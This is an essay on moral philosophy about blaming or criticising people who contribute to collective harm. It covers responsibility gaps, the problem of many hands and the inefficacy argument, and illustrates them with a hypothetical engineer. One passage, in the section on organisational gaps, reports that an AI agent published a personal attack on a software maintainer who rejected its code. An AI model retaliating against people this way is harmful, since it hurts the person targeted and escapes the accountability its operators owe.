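# Criticising people who contribute to collective harm without blaming them

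## What blame is and what it requires

Blame is a negative response to a person for a wrong they are responsible for. Philosophers disagree about what the response consists of, though many take it to be a form of anger, such as resentment or indignation. Blame is one kind of moral criticism, which covers any way of telling someone that their conduct falls short morally. Most philosophical writing on blame starts from cases involving two people, such as someone breaking a promise, insulting a friend or cheating on a spouse. But many serious harms come from hundreds or thousands of people acting together, who each contribute little and have reasons that look acceptable. It can seem unfair to blame any one of them, but also wrong to say nothing to them.

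In a hypothetical case, Mara is one of 300 engineers at a company that is rushing a new industrial solvent to market. Two other firms are racing to sell a similar product. Mara knows that nobody has properly tested what the solvent does to the people who will work with it. She did not set the schedule and cannot change it alone. If she resigned, the company would soon replace her. Managers at each of the three firms say they are hurrying because the other two would not slow down even if theirs did.

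A friend who hears this over dinner could call Mara's work shameful, ask how Mara reconciles it with what she knows, or admit that she had hoped for better from her. She could also suggest that the engineers press together for longer tests, or change the subject. Some of these responses are plainly blame and others may not be. Mara's likely answers ("it isn't my decision", "someone else would do it") are much stronger objections to some of them than to others.

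### Cause, wrong, blameworthiness, blame

People who say that someone is "to blame" may mean only that the person caused something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a ruined harbour and a cat that is to blame for a broken vase. If the solvent turns out to scar people's lungs, Mara's work will be among the causes, and so will the work of the driver who delivered the drums. Saying that they are to blame in this sense does not criticise either of them.

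Acting wrongly is different from causing harm and can happen without it. If the solvent proves safe, selling it untested may still have been wrong, because the firms risked other people's health. A person who acts wrongly is blameworthy, meaning that they deserve blame, only if they were also responsible for the wrong and had no good excuse.

Blaming someone is a step beyond judging that she deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a criminal who sees that a crime is wrong but admires his partner's skill in committing it and does not blame his partner. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has pointed out that people can also go on blaming someone they know to be innocent. Schönherr (2022), in *Blameless Moral Criticism*, separates the same three things: a person's blameworthiness, a critic's judgment that she is blameworthy, and the response by which the critic holds her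 to account. Mara's friend might think that Mara deserves blame but not blame her, out of affection or because the friend's own job is no better morally.

### The conditions of blameworthiness

Robin Zheng's *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* (2021) follows the usual standard, on which judging a person blameworthy establishes that she acted wrongly and was fully responsible for it. Full responsibility means that she had the relevant moral capacities and lacked any excuse or justification. Spelled out, the conditions for blame are wrongdoing, moral competence, control and knowledge.

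Moral competence is the general ability to reflect on how to behave, reason about it and act on the result. Small children do not have it yet, and philosophers dispute whether psychopaths do. Control is a person's power over what she does on a particular occasion. Someone forced by a robber to open a safe has little control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists manipulation, temptation and the pressure of a situation as other things that reduce it by degrees. Knowledge matters because a person who could not have known what her act would do seems no more blameworthy than one who could not help it. It is less settled whether ignorance also excuses people when it is their own fault. This question matters in large organisations, where people have many chances to avoid learning what their work does.

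Mara is a competent adult who controls her own work, though not the launch. She does not know that the solvent is harmful, but she knows that nobody has found out whether it is, which is enough to make her responsible for considering the risk. She therefore cannot easily escape blame by claiming a lack of competence, control or knowledge. It is harder to establish that she did something wrong, because it is far from obvious that doing one three-hundredth of a firm's engineering work, competently and legally, is wrong.

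Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances, as when a passer-by smashes a car window because a child inside is overheating. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person deserves blame for it, as when a nurse injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. Strawson (1962) grouped both kinds of plea together in *Freedom and Resentment*, the lecture that most later work on blame builds on. He put excuses such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" with the justification "It was the only way" because someone who accepts any of them still regards the person as a responsible adult and drops only the resentment over this one injury. He distinguished these from pleas such as "He's only a child", which give us reason to stop seeing the person as a fit target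 for resentment at all.

The distinction helps to sort what Mara might say. "The lab told us the tests were complete" would be an excuse, but a false one in her case. "Someone else would do it" doesn't bear on what she knew or controlled, so it cannot excuse her. If it works, it justifies her staying by showing that it makes nothing worse. The managers' argument about their rivals has the same form. "I can't afford to lose this job" is harder to place. It might show that staying isn't wrong, or only that few people in her position would manage to leave, though she ought to.

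### What blaming consists of

On one old view, to blame someone is simply to judge them. A critic who blames Mara enters a mark against her in a moral ledger. The case of the admiring accomplice is one objection to such views. Another is the philosopher Gary Watson's complaint that they turn us into "moral clerks" who record faults from a distance. Most current accounts add something to the judgment, but they differ on what.

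Strawson thought that blame adds an emotional response. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will feel real resentment only in the second case, because what I resent is his attitude. Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes, and he thought that they rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill from other people. We feel resentment when we are injured ourselves, and indignation on behalf of someone else. He contrasted these feelings with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. He wrote that we may fight or negotiate with a person we see wholly in that way, but we cannot quarrel with them.

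Mara bears nobody any ill will, but a critic who follows Strawson could be indignant if she were indifferent to the people who will breathe the substance. If she lies awake over the missing tests, the critic has less reason for indignation. Someone else might excuse Mara by describing her as the predictable product of salaries and competition, and ask only which regulation would change her behaviour. That person has taken what Strawson called the objective attitude to a normal adult. Strawson allowed that we can do this for a while, as an aid to policy, though it is an odd way to treat a friend.

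R. Jay Wallace turned Strawson's suggestions into a definition, which he summarises in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (Wallace 2024). On this definition, we hold people accountable when we are disposed to react with resentment, indignation or guilt if they violate moral expectations, and we blame them when we actually have one of these feelings about what they did. He regards all three as angry emotions. He now ties this "reactive blame" to cases in which one person wrongs another by flouting an obligation to him. This makes Mara difficult to blame in this sense, because a critic would have to explain what this one engineer owes, and has failed to give, to a worker who will clean machine parts with the solvent in five years' time.

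The standard objection to emotional accounts is that people seem able to blame coldly. George Sher's example is that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling much. Defenders reply that without the emotion we are only judging Nero blameworthy. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that a cool response cannot be blame, and cool responses are the ones most in dispute in a case like Mara's. Even Wallace calls blame "a protean phenomenon" and presents the angry kind as one form among several.

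Sher's own account replaces the anger with a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person blames someone when she believes that he acted badly and wishes, out of her general commitment to morality, that he had not. This belief and desire together explain why blamers tend to get angry or demand apologies, but a person can blame without doing either. On this view, anyone who thinks Mara is acting badly and sincerely wishes she had chosen otherwise already blames her, however gently. Critics think this definition is too broad. Angela Smith gives the example of a guilty son's mother, who may believe that he did wrong and wish with all her heart that he had not, but still not blame him.

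T. M. Scanlon explains blame in terms of relationships instead. On his account, to judge someone blameworthy is to judge that her conduct has impaired her relations with other people, and to blame her is to revise one's own attitudes and intentions towards her accordingly. Mara's friend might stop confiding in her, or no longer recommend her for jobs that require integrity. Blame of this kind doesn't require anger, which is why Wallace complained that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame". Others doubt that blame requires an impaired relationship. Susan Wolf describes a hot-headed, loving family whose members blame one another constantly and stay as close as ever. Sher raises the case of strangers, since most victims of car theft have no relationship with the thief. Scanlon answers that all rational beings stand in a "moral relationship" to one another. On his account, a worker who breathes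 the solvent and will never meet Mara can blame her only if that answer is right.

Other philosophers define blame by its function, which they most often take to be protest. Resentment is a protest against a wrong, and Smith thinks the changes of attitude that Scanlon describes can be too, as long as the person makes them as a protest. On this view, blaming Mara means objecting to what her conduct implies, perhaps that harming the workers' lungs is acceptable for the sake of an early launch. But protest normally has an audience, and Brink and Nelkin (2024) argue that accounts based on communication or function are poorly suited to explaining private blame, where the aggrieved person never voices the grievance. Watson's suggestion that resentment is "incipiently communicative" offers only part of an answer.

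These disagreements matter because they affect which behaviour counts as blame. Suppose Mara's friend thinks Mara is acting wrongly, feels sad but not angry about it, and begins to see less of her. On Wallace's account of reactive blame, the friend is not blaming Mara. On Scanlon's account she is, provided that she keeps her distance because of what Mara's conduct has done to their friendship. On Sher's account she is also blaming Mara if she wishes on moral grounds that Mara had turned the work down. On the protest view, it depends on whether keeping her distance is a way of objecting or only a way of avoiding awkwardness.

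### Three ways of being responsible

Watson argued in 1996 that "responsible" has two meanings. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses what she stands for, so that we can call it cowardly or generous of her. She is accountable for it when it is fair to expose her to sanctions for it. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) that Watson thought neither kind of responsibility reduces to the other, while some writers held that only attributability is real responsibility and others held that only accountability is.

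*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker 2011) distinguishes the three kinds of responsibility named in its title. A person is answerable if she is open to assessment for the reasons she takes to justify what she did. An attitude can be attributable to someone who is not answerable for it. The mother of a serial killer may go on caring about him against her own judgment, and her love is attributable to her because it shows who she is, but she is not answerable for it because she can give no reasons for it. A person is accountable if she is liable to sanction for flouting the basic demands of a relationship, and Shoemaker counts an expression of resentment as a sanction.

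Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with two stories about a married couple. In the first, Martha hints every year at the anniversary present she would like, but George misses the hint and brings carnations, her least favourite flowers. Disappointed, she gives up hinting. In the second, she discovers that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

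In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She retells the carnations story in a version where Martha loses patience and asks George, with open resentment, why he bothers. George has done the same thing in both versions, so Martha's resentment cannot change the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith concludes that the carnations case differs from adultery only in how serious the failure is. Her retelling is effective against any attempt to infer the kind of responsibility from the victim's reaction. It is less effective against Shoemaker's other distinction, which Smith acknowledges in a footnote, between breaking a basic demand of marriage and only falling short of what a marriage could be. That distinction doesn't depend on how Martha reacts.

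Mara's job may express little about what she stands for; perhaps she took it because she likes chemistry. She is certainly answerable for it, since she stays for reasons and can give them. Whether she is accountable in Shoemaker's sense depends on whether she has broken a demand that other people are entitled to enforce, which raises the same doubt about whether she has done wrong. Her friend can ask her to explain herself without first settling that doubt. For Smith, being answerable for something means only that one could legitimately be criticised for it if it violated a moral norm.

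### A separate response, or mild blame

Mara's friend might conclude that Mara has done nothing wrong, but still think she could do better and tell her so. The friend may then be criticising Mara without blaming her, or blaming her a little.

Schönherr argues that criticism without blame is a distinct kind of response. His main example is moral disappointment, a cool emotion that inclines people to withdraw. He starts from the distinction between permissible and impermissible acts. Showing that an act was permissible is normally enough to rebut indignation about it. He reasons that if permissible and impermissible conduct differ in kind, it would be surprising if the proper responses to them differed only in strength.

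On the opposing view, the friend's remark is a mild form of blame. Smith places disappointment, resentment and explicit reproach on "a single continuum" of responses, all of which presuppose that the person is answerable. Douglas Portmore builds a theory of blame around disappointment or disapproval, and Michael McKenna is sympathetic to counting disappointment as blame if it has a communicative role. Sher's account also tends to support this view. Schönherr grants that if blaming consisted only in wishing that someone had not acted badly, small moral failings and serious wrongs might call for the same response in different strengths.

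Some philosophers think the label "blame" matters less than it seems to. Zheng writes that "very little hinges" on whether a response counts as blame, as long as we can distinguish criticism that licenses a sanction from criticism that offers feedback. Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, observes that "blame" already covers several reactions, each with its own conditions: an indignant person looks down on the target, a resentful person tries to get even, and a person can wish that someone had done better without doing either.

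Whether her friend's disappointment counts as blame does matter for Mara, though. If it is a separate kind of response, the friend can express it without proving that Mara did wrong, and "someone else would do it" may be irrelevant. If it is mild blame, and the usual conditions of blameworthiness apply, then the friend is making a small accusation, and Mara may ask what exactly she did wrong, just as she would if the friend were angry.

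## How responsibility is lost when many people contribute

If the solvent causes injuries, people will ask who is to blame for the launch before they ask about Mara, and there may be no good answer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 1980). He wrote that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He thought the usual answers, which appeal to a hierarchy or to the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had helped to cause and whether they had a good excuse.

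Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what software does: many people contribute to it, people attribute harm to bugs, they shift blame to a convenient target, and owners of the software disclaim liability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) places her among writers who mostly treat such barriers as removable through better standards, auditing and institutional reform.

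The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues made the definition of the problem of many hands stricter. Writing about climate change in 2012, they described the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally troubling. In their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they said it arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. They recommend involving people in designing the procedures that divide responsibilities among them, and training professionals to take on responsibilities of their own accord. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubted that people with different moral theories would agree on what a fair division is.

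This definition assumes that a group can be morally responsible, which some philosophers deny. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks this question matters less than it seems. We can fine or condemn a company whether or not it is a moral agent, and its members will feel the consequences. If we hold only the company responsible, we treat all its members as equally guilty or excuse them all, whatever each did.

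### How the conditions of blame come apart

Suppose that three of Mara's colleagues had a part in the launch. A tester exposed rats to the vapour for two weeks. He knows and wrote in his report that this reveals little about the effects on people who will breathe it for years, but he has no say over the launch date. A manager could postpone the launch, but she read only a one-page summary that listed the vapour test as passed. The head of sales has boasted that he would sell the solvent whatever the tests showed, as long as it reached customers before the rival products. He has read neither document and doesn't set the date.

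We could easily blame someone who knew about the missing tests, could have postponed the launch and meant to go ahead anyway. No single person at Mara's firm meets all three conditions. The tester knew about the missing tests but couldn't postpone the launch, while the manager could have postponed it but thought the solvent had passed. The head of sales was willing to put people at risk, the kind of attitude Strawson thought we resent, but he also believed the tests had gone well, so his willingness made no difference. Mara knows about as much as the tester and has even less control over the launch.

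None of these people meant to injure anyone, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes the philosopher Stephen Sverdlik, who thinks it unfair to blame a person for a result they did not intend. Taken literally, this would excuse a drunk driver for hitting people, so not meaning to injure anyone isn't enough to clear the firm's staff.

The manager's defence is also weaker than it looks. In his 2017 essay, Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive lacks that excuse if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee which subordinate would skip which procedure. Such mistakes are probable wherever people have strong incentives to finish fast. A manager in a three-way race has good reason to expect hurried testing, so relying on one page looks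 negligent. For nobody to be blameworthy, the manager must have taken reasonable care and still been misled, and the tester must have done all he could to get his warning to her.

A teaching case in TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands* comes closer to that. A researcher studies a new fire-resistant material, a designer hired by the director of a fire brigade makes outfits from it, and a cleaner washes them. The material turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder, and the cleaner dies. According to the course, none of these individuals is responsible. But nobody in the story seems to have known of the danger or skipped an obvious test, so the death may have been an accident in which no one did anything wrong. The solvent case is more troubling because people inside the firm knew that something was missing.

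### Culprits who are hidden and culprits who do not exist

Suppose instead that the summary carried the tester's warning until one of three assistants deleted it to please the manager. That assistant is blameworthy, but if the firm kept no record of the change, outsiders cannot tell which of the three it was. This gap is epistemic, a gap in what people know. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, the philosopher van Hees treats the problem of many hands this way. He assumes that particular individuals are responsible and looks for a procedure that would identify them when evidence is scarce or expensive. In a real gap, a complete record would show that nobody met the conditions for blame.

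Critics and investigators can mistake structural failures for individual ones, or the reverse. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson complains that its report relied on phrases such as "Information was not shared", which do not identify who failed to share it. One co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The choice may have been politically sound, but it made it hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the structure of the agencies and how much to particular officials.

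Responsibility gaps can also be partial. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which some individuals were responsible, but leading theories do not assign them enough combined responsibility to cover all the harm. Thompson likewise thinks that the damage from a great organisational disaster will exceed the sum of individual faults, even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve. Perhaps so, but harm can also exceed fault when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at his phone for two seconds may kill a family, and few people would say that some of the blame for those deaths is unaccounted for.

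Some apparent gaps in responsibility may close if people can be blamed for a harm that no one person's conduct explains. In a case from *Being implicated*, an earthquake traps a man under a beam, and three passers-by, unaware of one another, ignore his cries. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could not. No single passer-by's conduct explains the man's death, but it still seems fitting to be indignant with each of them about the death, as well as about their indifference to his cries.

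### Two factories and a river

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to define exactly when nobody is responsible. They start from the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. The principle comes from a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, who was arguing against it. Under the definition they base on it, an agent is counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

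In their example, two factories, A and B, stand beside a river in which 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If A has 20 kg, B has 10 kg, and both dump everything, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by holding back and B could not. If each factory has 10 kg, the fish die only when both dump, and then both are responsible, because either could have saved them. A companion article, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), calls this diffusion of responsibility and warns that it can start a "circle of blame" in which each factory blames the other.

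The gap appears when factories A and B each have 20 kg to dump, enough to kill the fish on its own. If they decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other may dump. The fish die in three of the four possible outcomes, and nobody is responsible in any of them. The gap shrinks if A decides first and B sees A's choice. A is responsible for dead fish only if A has some choice that saves them whatever B chooses, written ∃a ∀b (the fish live). B already knows A's choice, so the condition for B is only that B has some choice that saves them, written ∃b (the fish live).

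| Outcome, with 20 kg at each factory | Fish | Responsible if both decide at once | Responsible if A decides first | Second-order responsible if A decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dumps | live | no one | no one | no one |
| Only B dumps | die | no one | B | no one |
| Only A dumps | die | no one | no one | A |
| Both dump | die | no one | no one | A |

The last column shows Jiang and Naumov's proposal for closing the gap. A could not guarantee that the fish would live, but by holding back it could have guaranteed that B would be responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the gap.

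Longer chains of decisions may need higher orders of responsibility. Suppose three factories with 20 kg each decide in turn and the first one dumps. Nobody is then even second-order responsible, but the first factory is third-order responsible, because it could have avoided that situation. Jiang and Naumov prove that if agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, and together produce a forbidden outcome, at least one of them is responsible at an order no higher than the number of agents. Checking whether order d is enough is a hard computing problem. It is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which means roughly that the question alternates "for every" and "there is" 2d + 1 times.

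The proof applies only to a limited extent to a case like Mara's, because it requires a fixed order in which each agent knows what the earlier ones did, and three firms racing in secret have no such order. The proof also changes what agents are blamed for. When A alone dumps 20 kg of poison and B keeps its own out of the river, people downstream will blame A for the dead fish, but on this definition they can blame A only for having made it impossible to blame B.

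The trouble comes from holding an agent responsible only if she could have guaranteed that the outcome was prevented. The economics paper *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees) uses a weaker test. An agent is responsible for an outcome if she could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, if her act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and if she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. On this test, a factory that dumps 20 kg is responsible whatever its neighbour does, because dumping that amount is enough to kill the fish and not dumping would have contributed nothing to their deaths.

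The same reasoning weakens the managers' argument that the other two firms would not have slowed down. Thompson argues similarly in his 2017 essay that if "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then no one is responsible. He would still count an act as a cause if it would have been needed had nobody else done enough to bring about the result. This test identifies who helped to cause a harm, but it doesn't settle whether a contribution that changes nothing can be wrong.

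### When committees leave nobody responsible

Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that no individual is responsible for. In a well-known candidate, adapted here from Philip Pettit, three directors of Mara's firm vote separately on whether the solvent works, whether it is legal and whether it is safe. The firm will launch it if a majority says yes to each question. One director doubts that it works, another that it is legal, and the third that it is safe. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm launches a product that all three directors think it should not launch. On Pettit's view, none of them is responsible for the launch.

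Braham and van Hees disagree, because each director could have voted no on all three questions. They regard such strategic voting as a reasonable option, so a director who doesn't use it is still responsible. Voting this way requires directors to misreport their opinions on two of the three questions, and someone who thinks a safety committee should never do that will still conclude that there is a void. Braham and van Hees also describe "epistemic voids", in which everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation. Nobody is responsible in these cases, so the gaps are real, but they think the conditions for them are peculiar enough to ignore in committees.

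They are less confident about people who act without a common procedure. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely. They also cite a more serious case, an account of Indian sharecroppers in which a similar failure of coordination is one source of poverty.

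Their main theorem is that if a procedure never leaves a void, and everyone responsible for an outcome is always responsible for exactly the same features of it, then one person must have the power to force any outcome. Procedures that share power must therefore allow either voids or fragmentation, their term for people being responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between three candidates until the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Alice works in Ben's field, so the member who voted for her is responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man. Charlie is a man who works in another field, so the member who voted for him is responsible for the appointment of a man but not for the choice of field.

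Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation, because a void could let culpable managers escape responsibility, and they think most institutions already prevent voids. Jiang and Naumov report that Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte later found necessary and sufficient conditions for voids in committees of this type. Voids are possible even when members may vote strategically, though not in the directors' case. A void can arise only where meeting the same criterion counts for a decision in some circumstances and against it in others, as when a farming policy's extra output is welcome in a shortage and wasteful in a glut.

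### Gaps that organisations make or keep

Some organisations deliberately avoid responsibility by refusing to find things out. Doorn (2011), in *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks*, describes a television tower that a firm called Riggers was assembling in Texas in 1982. Baskets attached to the last section of the antenna got in the way of the lifting cables. The manufacturer, Antenna Engineering, refused to let Riggers remove them because it had been held liable when baskets were badly refitted on an earlier job. Riggers then devised a lifting plan without an engineer, and Antenna Engineering refused to review it, again for fear of liability. The bolts in the improvised lifting gear broke and five people died.

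Riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, and the bolts were half as strong as they should have been. The bolt manufacturer settled out of court, and the other two firms lost no money. Doorn uses the case to show how hard it is to say who was responsible for the accident as a whole. The case also shows how fear of blame can separate knowledge from control, because the firm with the expertise deliberately avoided looking at the plan.

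Researchers who study AI suspect that this is common. Often one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a third uses the product. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cooper and colleagues and by Widder and Nafus, argue that each boundary between companies adds trade secrets, missing documents and another chance to pass on the blame. One machine-learning engineer they interviewed compared this with Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." They also cite Vesa and Tienari, who argued in 2022 that organisations exploit the absence of accountability for strategic advantage.

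Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews from a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical background, seven a legal one and seven a background in the social side of the technology. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts. They coded 23 interview passages about responsibility being lost inside an organisation, 24 about it being lost between organisations, and 13 about people actively deflecting blame. They also looked at talk that shields the people in charge by presenting AI as inevitable or beyond control, and found 27 passages about this in the papers but only four in the interviews.

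These are counts of passages from a small, hand-picked sample, and the researchers warn that they do not measure how common anything is. They are stronger evidence that AI professionals see responsibility getting lost than that companies lose it on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not notice the shielding talk or may take it for granted. This is possible but hard to test with these interviews. A company can also benefit from a gap it never planned. If its managers learn of the gap and keep it because it is convenient, they are open to much the same criticism as if they had created it.

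The study's strongest claim is that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". One of its examples is an AI agent, running on the open-source system OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify who was running it. This was a serious failure of accountability, but it looks like an epistemic gap, because someone had started the agent. The researchers also accept that changing an arrangement can make accountability possible again, so their claim covers only effort that leaves the arrangement as it is.

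### Responsibility for the arrangement

People who can change an arrangement that hides or scatters responsibility may be responsible for leaving it in place. Thompson's 2017 answer builds on this idea. He thinks we may hold officials responsible for the harms a defective structure causes, including very large ones, when they have the knowledge and power to correct it and fail to do so. Gaps in responsibility are then rarer than they seem, because we can look beyond the people who were closest to the accident.

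Thompson's example is the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers had obtained approval for riskier pipes and casings than their company's standards required, and supervisors had ignored early warnings about equipment. These mistakes happened under an agency whose job was both to promote offshore drilling and to regulate it. The US government split up the agency afterwards. Even if no single engineer was to blame for the spill, Thompson's approach lets us ask who could have separated the two jobs earlier but did not.

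Thompson recognises that this search can run into the problem of many hands again. An organisation's structure is often the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left, and those who knew about a defect may have had no power to fix it. He therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance, with enough independence and knowledge to monitor the structure and recommend changes, so that we will know whom to blame if they neglect these duties. This would help more with future disasters than with past ones. Someone must also appoint the overseers, and a firm racing its competitors has little reason to do so.

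At Mara's firm, the obvious people to consider holding responsible are those who decided that managers would see a one-page summary and that testers could not stop a launch. If a founder made those rules twenty years ago and has since died, responsibility may fall on the directors who could have changed them. Mara could not have changed the rules, so blaming the directors would not settle whether her own small share of the work was wrong.

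## Whether a contribution that changes nothing can be wrong

Mara could defend her share of the work by arguing that it harms nobody. If she resigned tomorrow, the solvent would probably go on sale on the same day and the same people would breathe it. Philosophers call this reasoning the inefficacy argument:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. Mara makes nothing worse by staying in her job.
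3. So it is not wrong for her to stay.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, gives a more cautious version. If one person's act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives her no reason to refrain, though she may have other reasons, such as a promise. Even this version is troubling, because the danger to people's lungs seems to be exactly what makes it wrong to rush the solvent out. And if the argument works for Mara, it works for most of her 299 colleagues, so hundreds of people could together cause serious injuries without any of them doing anything wrong.

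### A Sunday drive and a thousand torturers

The best-known defence of the argument's conclusion is *It's Not My Fault* (2005), in which Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He felt that it was, but he could not defend any of the moral principles he considered that might explain why. The obvious one forbids causing harm, but the floods and storms will be just as bad whether or not he takes his drive. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the conclusion again in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, limiting it to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases.

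Sinnott-Armstrong still thought drivers could be criticised. He allowed that it is morally better not to waste fuel, that we might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and that people who regularly drive this way should perhaps feel ashamed. He also thought citizens should press their governments to ban wasteful driving. So someone who accepts that Mara does nothing wrong can still tell her she could do better.

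The conclusion is much harder to accept in a case that *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) made famous. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If the inefficacy argument is sound, this change of method is enough to make what each torturer does no longer wrong.

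Parfit thought that each torturer acted just as wrongly as before, and he considered two explanations. One is that each torturer does make a difference. Pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, and a tiny increase for each of a thousand victims may add up to as much suffering as each torturer used to inflict on one. The other is that an act can be wrong without making a difference, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In 1984 he relied on the second explanation because he expected fewer people to dispute it.

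Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he imagines a torturer who offers his nephew a turn on the machines while the other torturers are on holiday. Lightning has already half primed the machines. Parfit could not see why it should matter whether lightning or other torturers had done this, since the victims would feel the same either way. He now thought that the effects of the single act explain why it is wrong, and that we never need to appeal to what the group does.

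This explanation depends on imperceptible differences in pain, which many people find hard to believe in. Parfit's best argument for them is about thirst. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among a thousand thirsty men. Once a hundred people have poured, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and he could not notice another thousandth. If an addition he cannot notice does nothing for his thirst, each of the remaining 900 pints leaves his thirst at least as bad as it was, so a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than if he had drunk a tenth of one. That conclusion is absurd, so we must either accept that an unnoticeable addition can relieve thirst or deny that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next.

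The torturers are a poor model for Mara in one respect, because they set out to cause pain and we would condemn them for that whatever effect each of them had. Parfit saw this problem, and in 1988 he suggested replacing them with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who fail to repair the devices that clean their exhaust fumes. Mara is more like these drivers, because she does something ordinary for ordinary reasons.

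### Small chances of large harms

Mara's leaving would probably either change nothing or be the one departure that makes the firm miss its launch date, rather than slightly reduce the damage to every user's lungs. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in cases like this the second premise of the inefficacy argument is false, or at least that nobody is entitled to assume it.

His main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens a factory farm raises, but every twenty-fifth causes it to raise 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of her purchase is one chicken's suffering. More generally, if n people act and one of their acts triggers a total harm B, each person has a 1/n chance of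 triggering it, which gives an expected harm of B/n. If their acts bring a total benefit g, each person's share is g/n. So if the total harm outweighs the total benefit, each person's expected harm also outweighs their share of the benefit.

The same reasoning applies to Mara. Suppose there is a 1 in 900 chance that her leaving would delay the launch long enough for proper tests, and that the delay would prevent 900 injuries. By leaving, she would prevent one injury in expectation. Suppose also that the firm is 95% likely to replace her with an equally good engineer, in which case there is no delay. The expected number of injuries prevented falls to 0.05, equivalent to a one in twenty chance of preventing a single injury. That still gives her some reason to leave, but whether she must give up her job depends partly on how much she would lose.

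*Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change* (Galvin and Harris, 2014) raises three objections to this approach. One is that almost any act has a remote chance of doing great good as well as great harm. A man driving to a coffee shop might come across an accident and save a child who will one day invent a clean source of energy. Another is that Kagan has not done the calculations, and a small enough chance of disaster can be worth taking for a modest benefit. Both are reasons to be careful with the figures. Mara has specific evidence that a delay would prevent injuries, but none that it would prevent any benefit. If she had such evidence, perhaps because the solvent would replace a more dangerous one, she should count it.

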